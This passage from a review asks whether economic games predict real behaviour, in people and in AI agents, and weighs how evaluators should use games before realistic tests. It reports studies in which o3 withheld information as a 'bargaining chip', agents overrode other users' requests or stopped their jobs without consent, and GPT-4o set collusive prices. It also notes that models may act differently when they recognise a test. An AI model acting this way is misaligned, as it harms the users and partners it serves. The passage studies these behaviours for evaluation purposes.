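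Most of the improvement came when players earned their money. Changing the recipient made people give more but didn't help to predict who would donate in the square. People who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 in the laboratory. When players earned the money, many more gave nothing in the game too. The final increase, from 0.58 to 0.65, could easily be due to chance. Wang and Navarro-Martinez added the features in a fixed order, so earning the money might matter less when the recipient is another student.

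None of this improved the prediction of volunteering. The two field behaviours were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people, so there was little reason to expect a game that closely resembled one to predict the other. By the fourth version, the game was very close to the donation behaviour it was supposed to predict. In both, a woman with a collection box asked people who had just been paid whether they would like to contribute. A correlation of 0.65 shows that people respond fairly consistently to that request, but it isn't evidence of a general trait of generosity.

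The participants in all four versions came from the same student population, so the gain came from changing the situation. This supports the argument in *Field Experiments* (2007) that for many laboratory games, a representative environment matters more than a representative group of people.

### Measuring more than once

A single donation is also a noisy measure of a person's generosity, since someone may be late for a class or have given to another collector that morning. Psychologists call the stable share of the variance in a measure its reliability. If random errors are independent, they reduce the observed correlation to

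observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game × reliability of field measure)

Suppose the true correlation between behavior in a game and behavior in the field is 0.5, but the reliability is 0.5 for one round of the game and 0.2 for one act in the field. The observed correlation is then 0.16. Averaging k measurements raises a reliability of ρ to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With seven rounds of the game and 14 acts in the field, the two reliabilities rise to 0.88 and 0.78, and the observed correlation rises to 0.41.

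Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's helpful acts every day for two weeks and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the predictions improved greatly as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. A simple game may therefore be a reasonable measure of how helpful someone is overall, even if it can't predict a single act, such as how they will respond to a charity collector.

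### Which setting a game should match

Researchers can explain almost any result if they haven't said beforehand what a game should predict. If no correlation appears, they can say the game was never meant for that setting, and if one does, they can usually think of a reason for it. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to establish what economists expect social preference games to predict. Of 52 papers in leading journals that used these games without any field data, 34 linked them to real settings, ranging from tipping to military action.

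Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also asked members of an association of experimental economists to name situations closely related to each game, and 89 people completed the survey. The table lists the most common types of answer.

| Game | What players do | Settings that economists named most often |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides the money | Charity (48%), social and household life (15%) |
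| Ultimatum | One proposes a division, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing | Negotiations (23%), labour relations (11%) |
| Trust | One sends money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other may return some | Finance and investment (19%), social and household life (19%) |
| Public goods | Each decides how much to pay into a shared fund | Social and household life (14%), environmental policy (13%), taxation (12%) |

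These expectations come mostly from people who use the games, and they may be wrong. Giving to charity is by far the most popular choice for the field behaviour that the dictator game should predict, yet in Barcelona the standard game correlated only 0.21 with it. Still, agreeing on a target beforehand makes such a disappointing result harder to dismiss. AI evaluators could likewise name, before running a game, the deployed behaviour that its score should predict.

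### Whether strategic skill carries over

Games of skill might predict behaviour in the field better than games that involve moral choices. The moral part of Levitt and List's model disappears when a choice has no moral side, which removes one reason for people to behave differently in a laboratory. Penalty kicks in football are a good test, because the kicker and the goalkeeper both have to be unpredictable and have practised this for years.

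In 2008 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij published an experiment in which Spanish professional footballers and students played a two-by-two game based on a penalty kick. The kicker's chances of winning were as follows:

| | Goalkeeper plays A | Goalkeeper plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker plays A | 60% | 95% |
| Kicker plays B | 90% | 70% |

If the kicker plays A with probability x, the goalkeeper is indifferent when

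60x + 90(1 − x) = 95x + 70(1 − x)

which gives x = 4/11, or about 36%. In the same way, the goalkeeper should play A with probability 5/11. The professionals came close to these frequencies, and their successive choices looked independent of one another. The students did worse. The professionals also played close to equilibrium in a four-by-four game that they had never seen before, which suggested that their skill carried over.

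Two later papers disputed this. John Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that professionals who had played an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second. Their overall frequencies looked right partly because these errors cancelled out, and an opponent who noticed the pattern could have exploited it. By this test, the students were closer to equilibrium play. In the same year, Levitt, List and David Reiley reported new experiments with professional poker players, bridge players and American soccer players. None of these groups played close to equilibrium. The researchers concluded that the professionals probably couldn't transfer their skill at randomising from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

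Auctions are another case. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field worth $100 million to any of them, and each company's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 million to $120 million. The highest estimate averages about $107 million with two bidders and about $114 million with six. A company that bids its own estimate will therefore usually win only when it has overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as more companies bid.

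Students in laboratory auctions fell for the winner's curse, and Kessler and Vesterlund report that professionals did too. They also cite Guillaume Fréchette's review of 13 studies that compared professionals with students in standard laboratory games. The professionals were closer to the theoretical prediction in only one of the studies. This gives little reason to think that experience in the field reliably improves play in the laboratory, though it doesn't prove that the professionals played badly, since students may have done equally well in some of the games.

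It is therefore unclear whether skill carries over better than generosity. The evidence is hard to compare because the studies of generosity correlate the same people's behaviour in two settings, while those of skill mostly compare groups. The studies of professionals also test transfer from the field to the laboratory, whereas evaluators need to know about transfer from the laboratory to the field. These studies are most relevant to the use of a pass mark, because if someone who is unpredictable at penalties can fail a game played with a payoff table, requiring everyone to pass the game first will reject some competent players.

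### People and models

Some of these problems are smaller for AI. An evaluator can test the model a company plans to use, so the evaluator does not need to generalise from student volunteers to traders. The evaluator can also start the model afresh and repeat a test a thousand times to average out noise, whereas Wang and Navarro-Martinez had to follow people for two weeks. An AI agent often receives both a game and a real negotiation as text, so the two settings may differ less for the agent than a laboratory and a public square do for a person.

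Other problems are worse with models than with people. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez could recruit hundreds of separate people, but there are far fewer models, and many are versions of one another. Even with 25 independent models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Models can also acquire a narrow skill much faster than people can. Nie and colleagues trained a small model on payoff tables for a few hours. It had no experience of markets that would have taught it the same skill, so its score is less likely than a footballer's to reflect wider competence.

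Scrutiny may also affect models differently from people. Levitt and List assume that people act more generously when watched because they care about doing the right thing and about what others think. A model that recognises a test could become either more or less cooperative, so evaluators can't assume that it will be more generous in the laboratory than outside it.

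## What games predict about AI agents in other settings

The evidence that games predict how AI models behave in other settings is stronger for skill than for cooperation. Most of this evidence, though, comes from using some games to predict play in other games.

### Fifty generated betting games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at one kind of game predicts skill at others. Its program generates two-player zero-sum betting games by combining randomly chosen parts, such as private cards, rounds of betting, auctions and chances to peek at the opponent's hand. It builds the rulebook from a description attached to each part. In one game, players start with ten chips, pay three to enter and get three cards each from a deck of eight. They can bet, peek and sometimes swap a card. At the end they add up their cards, gaining 3 for a pair of jacks and losing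 3 for each king.

The program rejects games that take too long, strongly favour one seat or contain rules that hardly ever apply. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 games, and the researchers picked 50 that were as different from one another as possible. Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine played in April and May 2026, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September and faced fewer opponents. The models played each deal twice, swapping seats, and remembered nothing from earlier deals. When the software couldn't read a reply, it made a random legal move. Default moves like these had ruined the bluffing benchmark, but here they made up at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

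Each model received a rating a, chosen so that differences in rating matched the results as closely as possible:

expected margin = a₁ − a₂

The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning three chips counts as six. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, 0.72, though its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, was far behind at −2.56.

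### Breaking even with a perfect player

The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. Each model took both seats, so a perfect player would break even on average. Five frontier models roughly broke even, losing 0.004 chips a deal, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal.

Breaking even with an equilibrium player is easier than playing the equilibrium, because a model that always picks the same action, as many did in Foster's matching pennies, may lose nothing until its opponent adapts. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore repeated each prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium requires a random choice. No model randomised in the right proportions, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. If the models had played the equilibrium everywhere else,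 an opponent who knew their habits could still have gained little in these games, about 0.02 chips a deal against Astra and 0.06 against the top models on average.

An agent playing the equilibrium could also lose chips to a weak opponent. In one three-card game, a player holding the jack should bluff with probability 9/13, which leaves an opponent with the queen indifferent between calling and folding. Llama always called with the queen, so Astra lost six chips every time it bluffed. Astra finished below average in that game despite having the highest rating overall.

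Most of the other 23 games were too large to solve, and those 23 include most of the games on which the models differed most. The five frontier models all broke even on the solved games, so that score can't rank them. The researchers predicted results elsewhere using the rating, which comes from matches between models on all 50 games. Their study therefore supports using small games as predictors more than it supports using distance from equilibrium as a score.

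### From betting to bargaining

Shadarevian and colleagues predicted how strong each model would be at ten new betting games before the models played any matches. The predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. On ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ratings was 0.83.

They also built six games that were less like the originals: three card games, a board game in which players couldn't see the whole board, a market in which two firms competed over many rounds, and a negotiation between two parties over a contract with four terms. The last two were not zero-sum. The betting ratings correlated at 0.66 to 0.88 with results in the individual games, and at 0.95 with the six combined.

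Models with higher ratings earned more for themselves in the negotiation (correlation 0.82). The correlation between ratings and a deal's total value to both sides was only 0.54, which is not statistically significant with ten models. The ratings would therefore be more useful to a company that wants a tough negotiator than to one that wants deals that benefit both sides.

### Holding general capability fixed

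A ranking may carry over to new games simply because some models are better at everything. To check this, the researchers used LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The table gives the ten models' ranks.

| Model | Betting games | Six new games | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 |
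| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation for ten models is

1 − 6Σd²/990

The squared rank differences between the betting games and the new games add up to 8, which gives a rank correlation of 0.95. Between LMArena and either set of games, they add up to 46, which gives a correlation of 0.72.

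A partial rank correlation estimates how closely two rankings would still agree after removing what each shares with a third. Here it is

(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.90

So the betting games provide some information about performance in the new games that LMArena doesn't, but ten models are too few to measure precisely how much. The researchers repeatedly drew ten models at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the figure each time. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.34, a modest relationship, to 1.00, a perfect one.

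Two models strongly influence the result. Astra is fifth on LMArena but first in both sets of games, while Fable is first on LMArena but fifth in both. Without them, the partial correlation falls to about 0.69. The gap between strong and weak models also accounts for much of the 0.95 correlation. A ranking that put the top five above the bottom five, but ordered each group at random, would still give a correlation of 0.76 on average.

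The researchers had specified a version of this test in advance, using two of the card games and the board game, and it gave a partial correlation of 0.98. They added the other three games, including the market and the negotiation, afterwards. LMArena is also an imperfect control because people vote for answers they like. A model that is good at long calculations might do well in both sets of games without special strategic skill, so a mathematics benchmark would have been a useful second control.

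Shadarevian and colleagues leave cooperative games, games with more than two players, agentic tasks and play over several deals to future work. Even their market and negotiation came with complete rules. Single deals gave the models little chance to learn about an opponent, and reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results. Such reasoning might matter more in a market where the same agents meet every day.

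### The same models in games and at work

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested the same 41 models in small games and in longer tasks with tools. All were open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models were not included. The models played six economic games with known equilibria in two groups of five. In one game, each of the ten players can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and what remains is tripled and shared equally. A player who takes a token gains 1 but reduces their own share by 0.3, so in equilibrium everyone takes 10 and ends up with 10, although each would get 30 if nobody took any.

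The same models then worked as four teams of two or three agents. The teams took turns analysing a dataset and wrote a scientific report. They could run code, send messages and ask another team to redo its work, and every action used up part of a shared budget. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew what an accurate report should contain. Another language model graded the reports from 17,388 runs.

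Behaviour in the games predicted the grades, even after the researchers controlled for model size, scores on three ordinary benchmarks and whether the model was a reasoning model. The table shows how the grades changed as each behaviour increased, but the pattern is hard to interpret.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort sets the payoff | Higher | Lower | Lower |
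| Contributions to avoid a shared loss | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Withdrawals to improve one's own work | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Taking from a shared pool | Lower | Higher | Unclear |
| Taking from a shared pool when players can punish | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Contributions to one's own group | Lower | Higher | Lower |

Only withdrawals were related in the same direction to all three grades, and they are an ambiguous measure of cooperation. In that game, ten players draw up to 10 units each from a shared pool to improve their work, and the project succeeds only if both groups' work is good enough. If everyone draws 5, the project fails and each player loses 5. If everyone draws 6, it succeeds and each gains 14. If everyone draws 10, it still succeeds, but each gains only 10. A high average withdrawal could therefore mean that a model is wasteful or that it does its share.

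The two measures of taking from a shared pool had large, opposite associations with quality, perhaps because they nearly duplicate each other. The stated intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis used 3,473 results but game behaviour differed only between the 41 models, and the published equation has no term for other differences between them. One published prompt also gives the group size as eight when it is five.

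One experiment in the study tested transfer more directly. In the games, prompting models to think about what others believe and intend moved them closer to the best outcome for everyone. The same kind of prompt made the science teams' reports slightly more complete, but not measurably more accurate or better written.

Kumar and colleagues describe their result as predictive, not causal. They predicted the quality of the reports rather than how cooperatively the agents behaved while writing them, so the result doesn't show whether a model that leaves tokens in the pool also uses the shared budget sparingly.

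### Forecasting cooperation

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. After observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, the method forecast its behaviour in others with an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best.

R² is the share of the variation that a forecast explains. If a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.51 means the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 × √0.49, or 14 points. This is a real improvement for a forecast based on a handful of scenarios, but an evaluator would still be unsure whether a model will cooperate 50% or 70% of the time. The held-out cases also appear to have been games, so the R² doesn't show how well the method would forecast behaviour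 in a real negotiation.

Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so an evaluator can't assume that a prompt that makes one company's model more cooperative will do the same for another's.

### When helping costs nothing

General capability is sometimes a poor guide to cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept it too. The researchers told every copy to maximise the whole system's revenue, which made the correct play obvious. A script that followed it completed about 204 tasks.

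OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as the script, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. Across eight models, all from 2025, the correlation between performance and a general-capability score was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could be strong in either direction.

The researchers automated half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When the software made all the requests, an agent could lower the score mainly by failing to share. When the software did all the sharing, an agent could lower the score only by failing to ask for information or hand in finished work. The table shows some results as percentages of the script's.

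| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

o3 could do the work but didn't share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared but struggled with the work. o3's private notes support this reading, since 39% of them contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

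o3-mini's result is harder to explain. The model answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version, but its output fell by two-thirds when the software made the requests. Automation seems to have changed how readily it shared, so the test did not simply measure a fixed trait.

In this setting, an equilibrium score can also miss an important propensity. An agent that cares only about its own revenue earns the same whether it sends a piece of information or withholds it, so equilibrium theory doesn't favor either choice. A test based on the agent's own payoff would therefore count o3's withholding as acceptable play.

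### Social scenarios and shared resources

Researchers have also tested cooperation in richer settings, but without scoring the agents separately on solved games for comparison. For the 2024 Concordia Contest, 25 teams submitted agents to play text-based social scenarios, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Some scenarios contained classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with conversation before each move. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1 in scenarios that the teams had not seen. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent supplied for comparison.

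Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, even though those came from the same five families. The teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Every agent also ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compared the software that teams built around the model and can't show whether a model's own behaviour carries over.

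Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They created 77 scenarios in which agents for different users share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared each team of agents with a single coordinator that served all the users. For the computing budget, they could calculate the most valuable set of jobs that would fit. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of that value, while a single Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%.

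A capability test with one agent can rank models in the wrong order for use in a team. In the clinic, when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a GPT-5.6 Sol coordinator working alone successfully booked 92.6% of urgent patients, and Opus 5 booked 84.6%. In teams where every patient had a separate agent, Sol's rate fell to 56.9% and Opus 5's to 70.2%.

Propensities also varied between settings. When agents shared a computing budget, Opus 5 agents never stopped another user's job without consent, while the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank such jobs about four to seven times per run. This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma results in Affonso's study, where an earlier Opus model cooperated far more than a small GPT model. But when agents shared a food order or a holiday booking, Opus 5 agents made at least one change that overrode another user's request in 72% of runs, compared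 with 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 77% for GPT-5.6 Terra. An evaluator who had seen only the computing budget results would have expected Opus 5 to do much better.

These overrides don't necessarily show indifference to other users, because the agent that placed the final order often hadn't yet seen the message containing the request. When the researchers reran failed cases and made agents read their messages first, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% in an ordinary rerun. A model's apparent tendency to override requests may therefore depend partly on how the software delivers messages.

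### The study still needed

The evidence that skill in solved games predicts capability elsewhere covers only other two-player games with written rules. No study has yet shown that it predicts how well frontier agents handle long tasks with tools. For propensity, a model's behaviour in a few games can partly predict its behaviour in other games. Kumar and colleagues link cooperation in games to the quality of later teamwork, but only for smaller models, and the direction of the link is inconsistent.

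A better study would test the same frontier agents in games and in open-ended settings. To measure capability, it could use newly generated zero-sum games and record how many chips an agent gives up with each decision. To measure propensity, it could raise the reward for defecting and record the point at which an agent stops cooperating. Affonso's 38 games would also be suitable, since the software is open and meant for retesting new models. The same agents would then trade in a market or share a computing budget. The researchers would record how much each agent earned for its user and whether it withheld information or interfered with others. They would write down their predictions before this second stage and control for scores on a reasoning benchmark.

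The main difficulty is finding enough agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 30 independent agents, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 86. There are not that many unrelated frontier models. Researchers could create more variation by randomly assigning different instructions to the same model, then check whether the instructions that change its play in games also change its behaviour in the market. This would not test whether games can rank models from different companies.

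The number of tokens required is another obstacle. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams processes 3.4 billion tokens. At that rate, testing 30 agents once each would take about 100 billion tokens, and the repeated runs needed to average out chance would add to that.

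## Whether realistic tests should wait for the games

Evaluators have to decide which tests to run first without waiting for a study of that size. The weak form of the staged strategy is easy to justify. The strong form, which holds back every agent that fails a game from realistic tests, makes sense only if failure is a reliable sign of a problem with the agent.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

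Suppose 20% of agents have a serious defect, such as a tendency to cheat trading partners. Suppose 60% of the defective agents fail a certain game, as do 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 agents, 120 of the 200 defective ones fail, and so do 80 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 200 agents that fail, 120 are therefore defective, or 60%. Of the 800 that pass, 80 are defective, or 10%. The table compares this game with one that only 15% of defective agents fail.

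| Defective agents that fail | Failures among 200 defective agents | Failures among 800 sound agents | Chance of a defect after a fail | Chance of a defect after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10% |
| 15% | 30 | 80 | 27% | 19% |

Passing the second game hardly changes the 20% chance that an agent is defective. If agents had to pass that game before moving on to realistic tests, 170 of the 200 defective agents would still move on, and 80 sound agents would be held back along with the other 30 defective ones.

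Doctors have to make the same calculation. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warns against confusing the share of ill people who test positive with the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. One test for carpal tunnel syndrome detected only 5% of cases, yet 96% of people with a negative result did not have the syndrome, which implies that only about 4% of the sample had it. An evaluator could likewise find that nearly every agent that passed a game was sound, even though the game had detected almost none of the unsound ones.

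To measure a detection rate, researchers need what Trevethan calls a reference standard, a more authoritative test of the same condition. For an agent, that would be a realistic test or its record in use. But under the strong form, agents that fail the game never take the realistic test, so nobody learns how many of them were defective. If 10% of the agents that passed turn out to be defective, the rate before the game may have been 20%, in which case the game halved it, or it may already have been 10%, in which case the game was useless.

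Evaluators can estimate what share of defective agents the games catch by giving every agent both the games and the realistic tests for a while, whatever its game results. They would need many agents for a precise estimate. If they test 50 agents, 10 of which are defective, and six of those 10 fail the games, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 88%.

In medicine, a positive screening result normally leads to a more thorough test. If agents must pass a game before realistic testing, however, those that fail never get the more thorough test. This requirement makes sense if the realistic test is dangerous or very expensive, but only where evaluators already know that performance in the game tracks the defect that concerns them.

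Some games come close to this because they test directly for the defect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group never. A company could reasonably keep an agent that accepts such contracts out of a real market. Even here, requiring agents to pass the game first may be unnecessary, because Liang and Xu recommend software that checks the profit on every contract. The case for requiring agents to pass games that test for cheating or collusion is much weaker, because a model's cooperation in games has been a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.

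### When every agent passes

A game also stops being useful for screening agents once every agent passes it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and near the highest that any model has reached. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference. Games with freshly generated payoff tables can also become saturated once every model has learned to solve them.

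Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* that two-player zero-sum games can be poor for comparing models, because each game has only one value and models that all play near equilibrium can't outscore one another. They tested ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on five games. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, the models' scores ranged only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100. In a Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, scores ranged from 7.8 to 48.9. The researchers needed 20 runs of the Cournot game to put 95% of pairs of models in the same order as 300 runs did, compared with 200 runs of Colonel Blotto.

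Equal scores don't prove that the models played well. The models mostly divided their troops evenly, which Mammadli and colleagues describe as an equilibrium, but it isn't one in common versions of the game. With 12 troops and three battlefields, a player who sends 5, 5 and 2 wins two battlefields against an opponent who sends 4 to each. Models can tie because they all have the same weakness. Matches between them won't expose it, but a script that searches for the best response will. Measuring exploitability can also reveal weaknesses in frontier models that break even against an equilibrium player.

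Mammadli and colleagues recommend general-sum games for benchmarks meant to keep distinguishing between models, but these games often have no single correct answer. Suppose two firms play a Cournot game in which the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If they collude and each produces 3, each earns 18, but customers pay 6 per unit instead of 4. If only one cuts production to 3, it earns 15 and its rival earns 20. An evaluator who wants to rank the models must first decide whether the aim is to beat the rival, raise joint profits or keep prices low.

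Sometimes a different score is enough to separate the models. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a scripted counterpart. All but one reached a deal in more than 93% of the cases where one was possible, so the agreement rate was little help in identifying the best model. But the share of the available gains that these 12 models captured ranged from 52% to 69%. A game that every model passes can also remain useful, because if an updated agent suddenly fails it, the evaluator knows to look for a fault in the agent or the software.

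### The cost of waiting

Delay matters because companies replace their models quickly. Anthropic published the results of Project Deal in April 2026, four months after running it, by which time it called Claude Opus 4.5 "our then-frontier model". In May, *TERMS-Bench* reported results for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Suppose a company uses a model for 26 weeks, a realistic test takes eight weeks, and the games and any repairs take three. If the two run at the same time, the company has the test results for the last 18 weeks of the model's use. If the realistic test waits for the games, the company has them for only 15. More computers won't always shorten a long test, because each decision may depend on the one before. The evidence for requiring agents to pass the games first also goes out of date. By the time evaluators have measured how well a game detects a defect in 50 agents, many of those agents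 will be obsolete, and the next generation may fail differently.

Checks that take a few hours are still worth waiting for. A token limit that cuts off replies would ruin an expensive market test just as it ruined the bluffing benchmark, and testing with a scripted player can reveal the problem in an afternoon. Older results can also remain somewhat useful, since Liang and Xu tested about three generations of models and found some patterns held across them.

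### Tasks with a known optimum, and tests without one

Evaluators can use intermediate tasks between payoff tables and open markets. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) describes three: buying equipment within a budget, assigning workers to jobs, and setting prices. An agent gets 100 attempts at each task, with feedback after each attempt. The researchers generated the tasks from formulas, so they can compute the best answer. The agent doesn't know the formula and has to learn by experimenting, using tools and keeping notes.

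Larger versions of the tasks are harder, which helps to delay saturation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 100 on the basic scheduling task, 69 on the medium one and 36 on the hard one, and researchers can keep adding workers and jobs as models improve. The scores also have a practical meaning, since a 70 on the purchasing task means that the agent's plan supports 30% fewer workers than the best plan would. Fish and colleagues suggest that a business with thin margins might need a score above 90 or 95. Most games provide less basis for setting a pass mark.

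*EconEvals* also includes litmus tests, which measure tendencies where there is no right answer. In one, an agent assigns workers to tasks and has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay. A score of 0 means it put equality first, and 1 means it put revenue first. GPT-4o scored 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.16. The researchers also asked the models to pursue each goal on its own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well, with reliability scores above 0.9, so their compromises probably reflect a preference. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.33 on the litmus test but only 0.71 for reliability, so its result may partly reflect poor skill. A check like this addresses Tilli's worry that incompetence can look like cooperation.

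Fish and colleagues also treat pricing by two competing agents as a litmus test. Scoring agents on high joint profits would reward collusion, while scoring them on the best immediate response to the other firm's price would penalise strategies that earn more over many rounds. Of the three models, GPT-4o set the most collusive prices and, in a separate test, was the most willing to wait for a larger payment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least collusive and the least patient. Theory predicts this link, because collusion gives up profit now for more later, but the rankings of three models on two unrelated tests would match by chance one time in six.

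### Estimating a payoff table from a simulation

Many markets are too complicated for anyone to write down a payoff table, but researchers can estimate one by simulation. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes the method. The researcher chooses a few strategies, simulates every combination of them many times, and puts the average payoffs in a table. The researcher then solves that table like any other game, adds new strategies and repeats the process.

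In their example, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another by sealed bid, and each winner pays what they bid. Each bidder calculates how much the next good would add to the value of the goods they have already won, then bids 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. The table shows one bidder's average payoff over 10,000 simulations of each combination of percentages.

| The other two bid | Payoff from bidding 30% | Payoff from bidding 50% | Payoff from bidding 70% |
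|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 30% and 50% | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 50% and 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 30% and 70% | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 70% | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 70% and 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If everyone bids 30%, nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, but everyone bidding 50% is nearly one too, because a bidder who switches to 30% gains only 0.1. If payoffs varied between simulations with a standard deviation of 20, each average would have a standard error of 0.2, so the gain could be sampling error.

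The equilibrium also covers only the strategies in the table. A bidder might do better with a strategy outside it, such as bidding 20% or planning for the later auctions. Adding strategies quickly increases the number of combinations to simulate, especially with more players. Three interchangeable players with three strategies have ten distinct combinations, but ten players with ten strategies have 92,378. The simulation may also leave out something important about the real market.

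*Game of Phones* (2026) applies the method to conversations in which one language model plays a phone scammer and another plays a "baiter" who tries to counter the scam. The researchers estimate what each pair of tactics earns the scammer, compute the equilibrium, and compare it with the tactics the models actually choose. This gives an open conversation something like a known answer, though a more persuasive model might earn more from the same tactics, which would change the estimated payoffs. The method also reverses the order of testing in games first, because the researchers have to run the realistic simulation before they have a game to solve.

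### Adding one feature at a time

Another approach starts with a small game and gradually makes it more realistic. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026), two hospital managers decide whether to send each other emergency supplies, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, the hospitals share responsibility for keeping supplies available across the region. In the other, each manages only its own supplies. The researchers present both versions with five kinds of context and four layouts, for 40 conditions per model. They predicted beforehand that agents would send supplies more often in the regional version. Changing the layout, such as from prose to bullet points, gives an agent no reason to decide differently.

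Researchers can also add communication as a separate feature. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compares 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with and without messages. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent, and the two then failed to coordinate, with one retaliating just as the other returned to cooperation. In a game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both did so in round 18. These are only two games, but they suggest why an agent's cooperation without messages may poorly predict how it behaves once it can explain itself.

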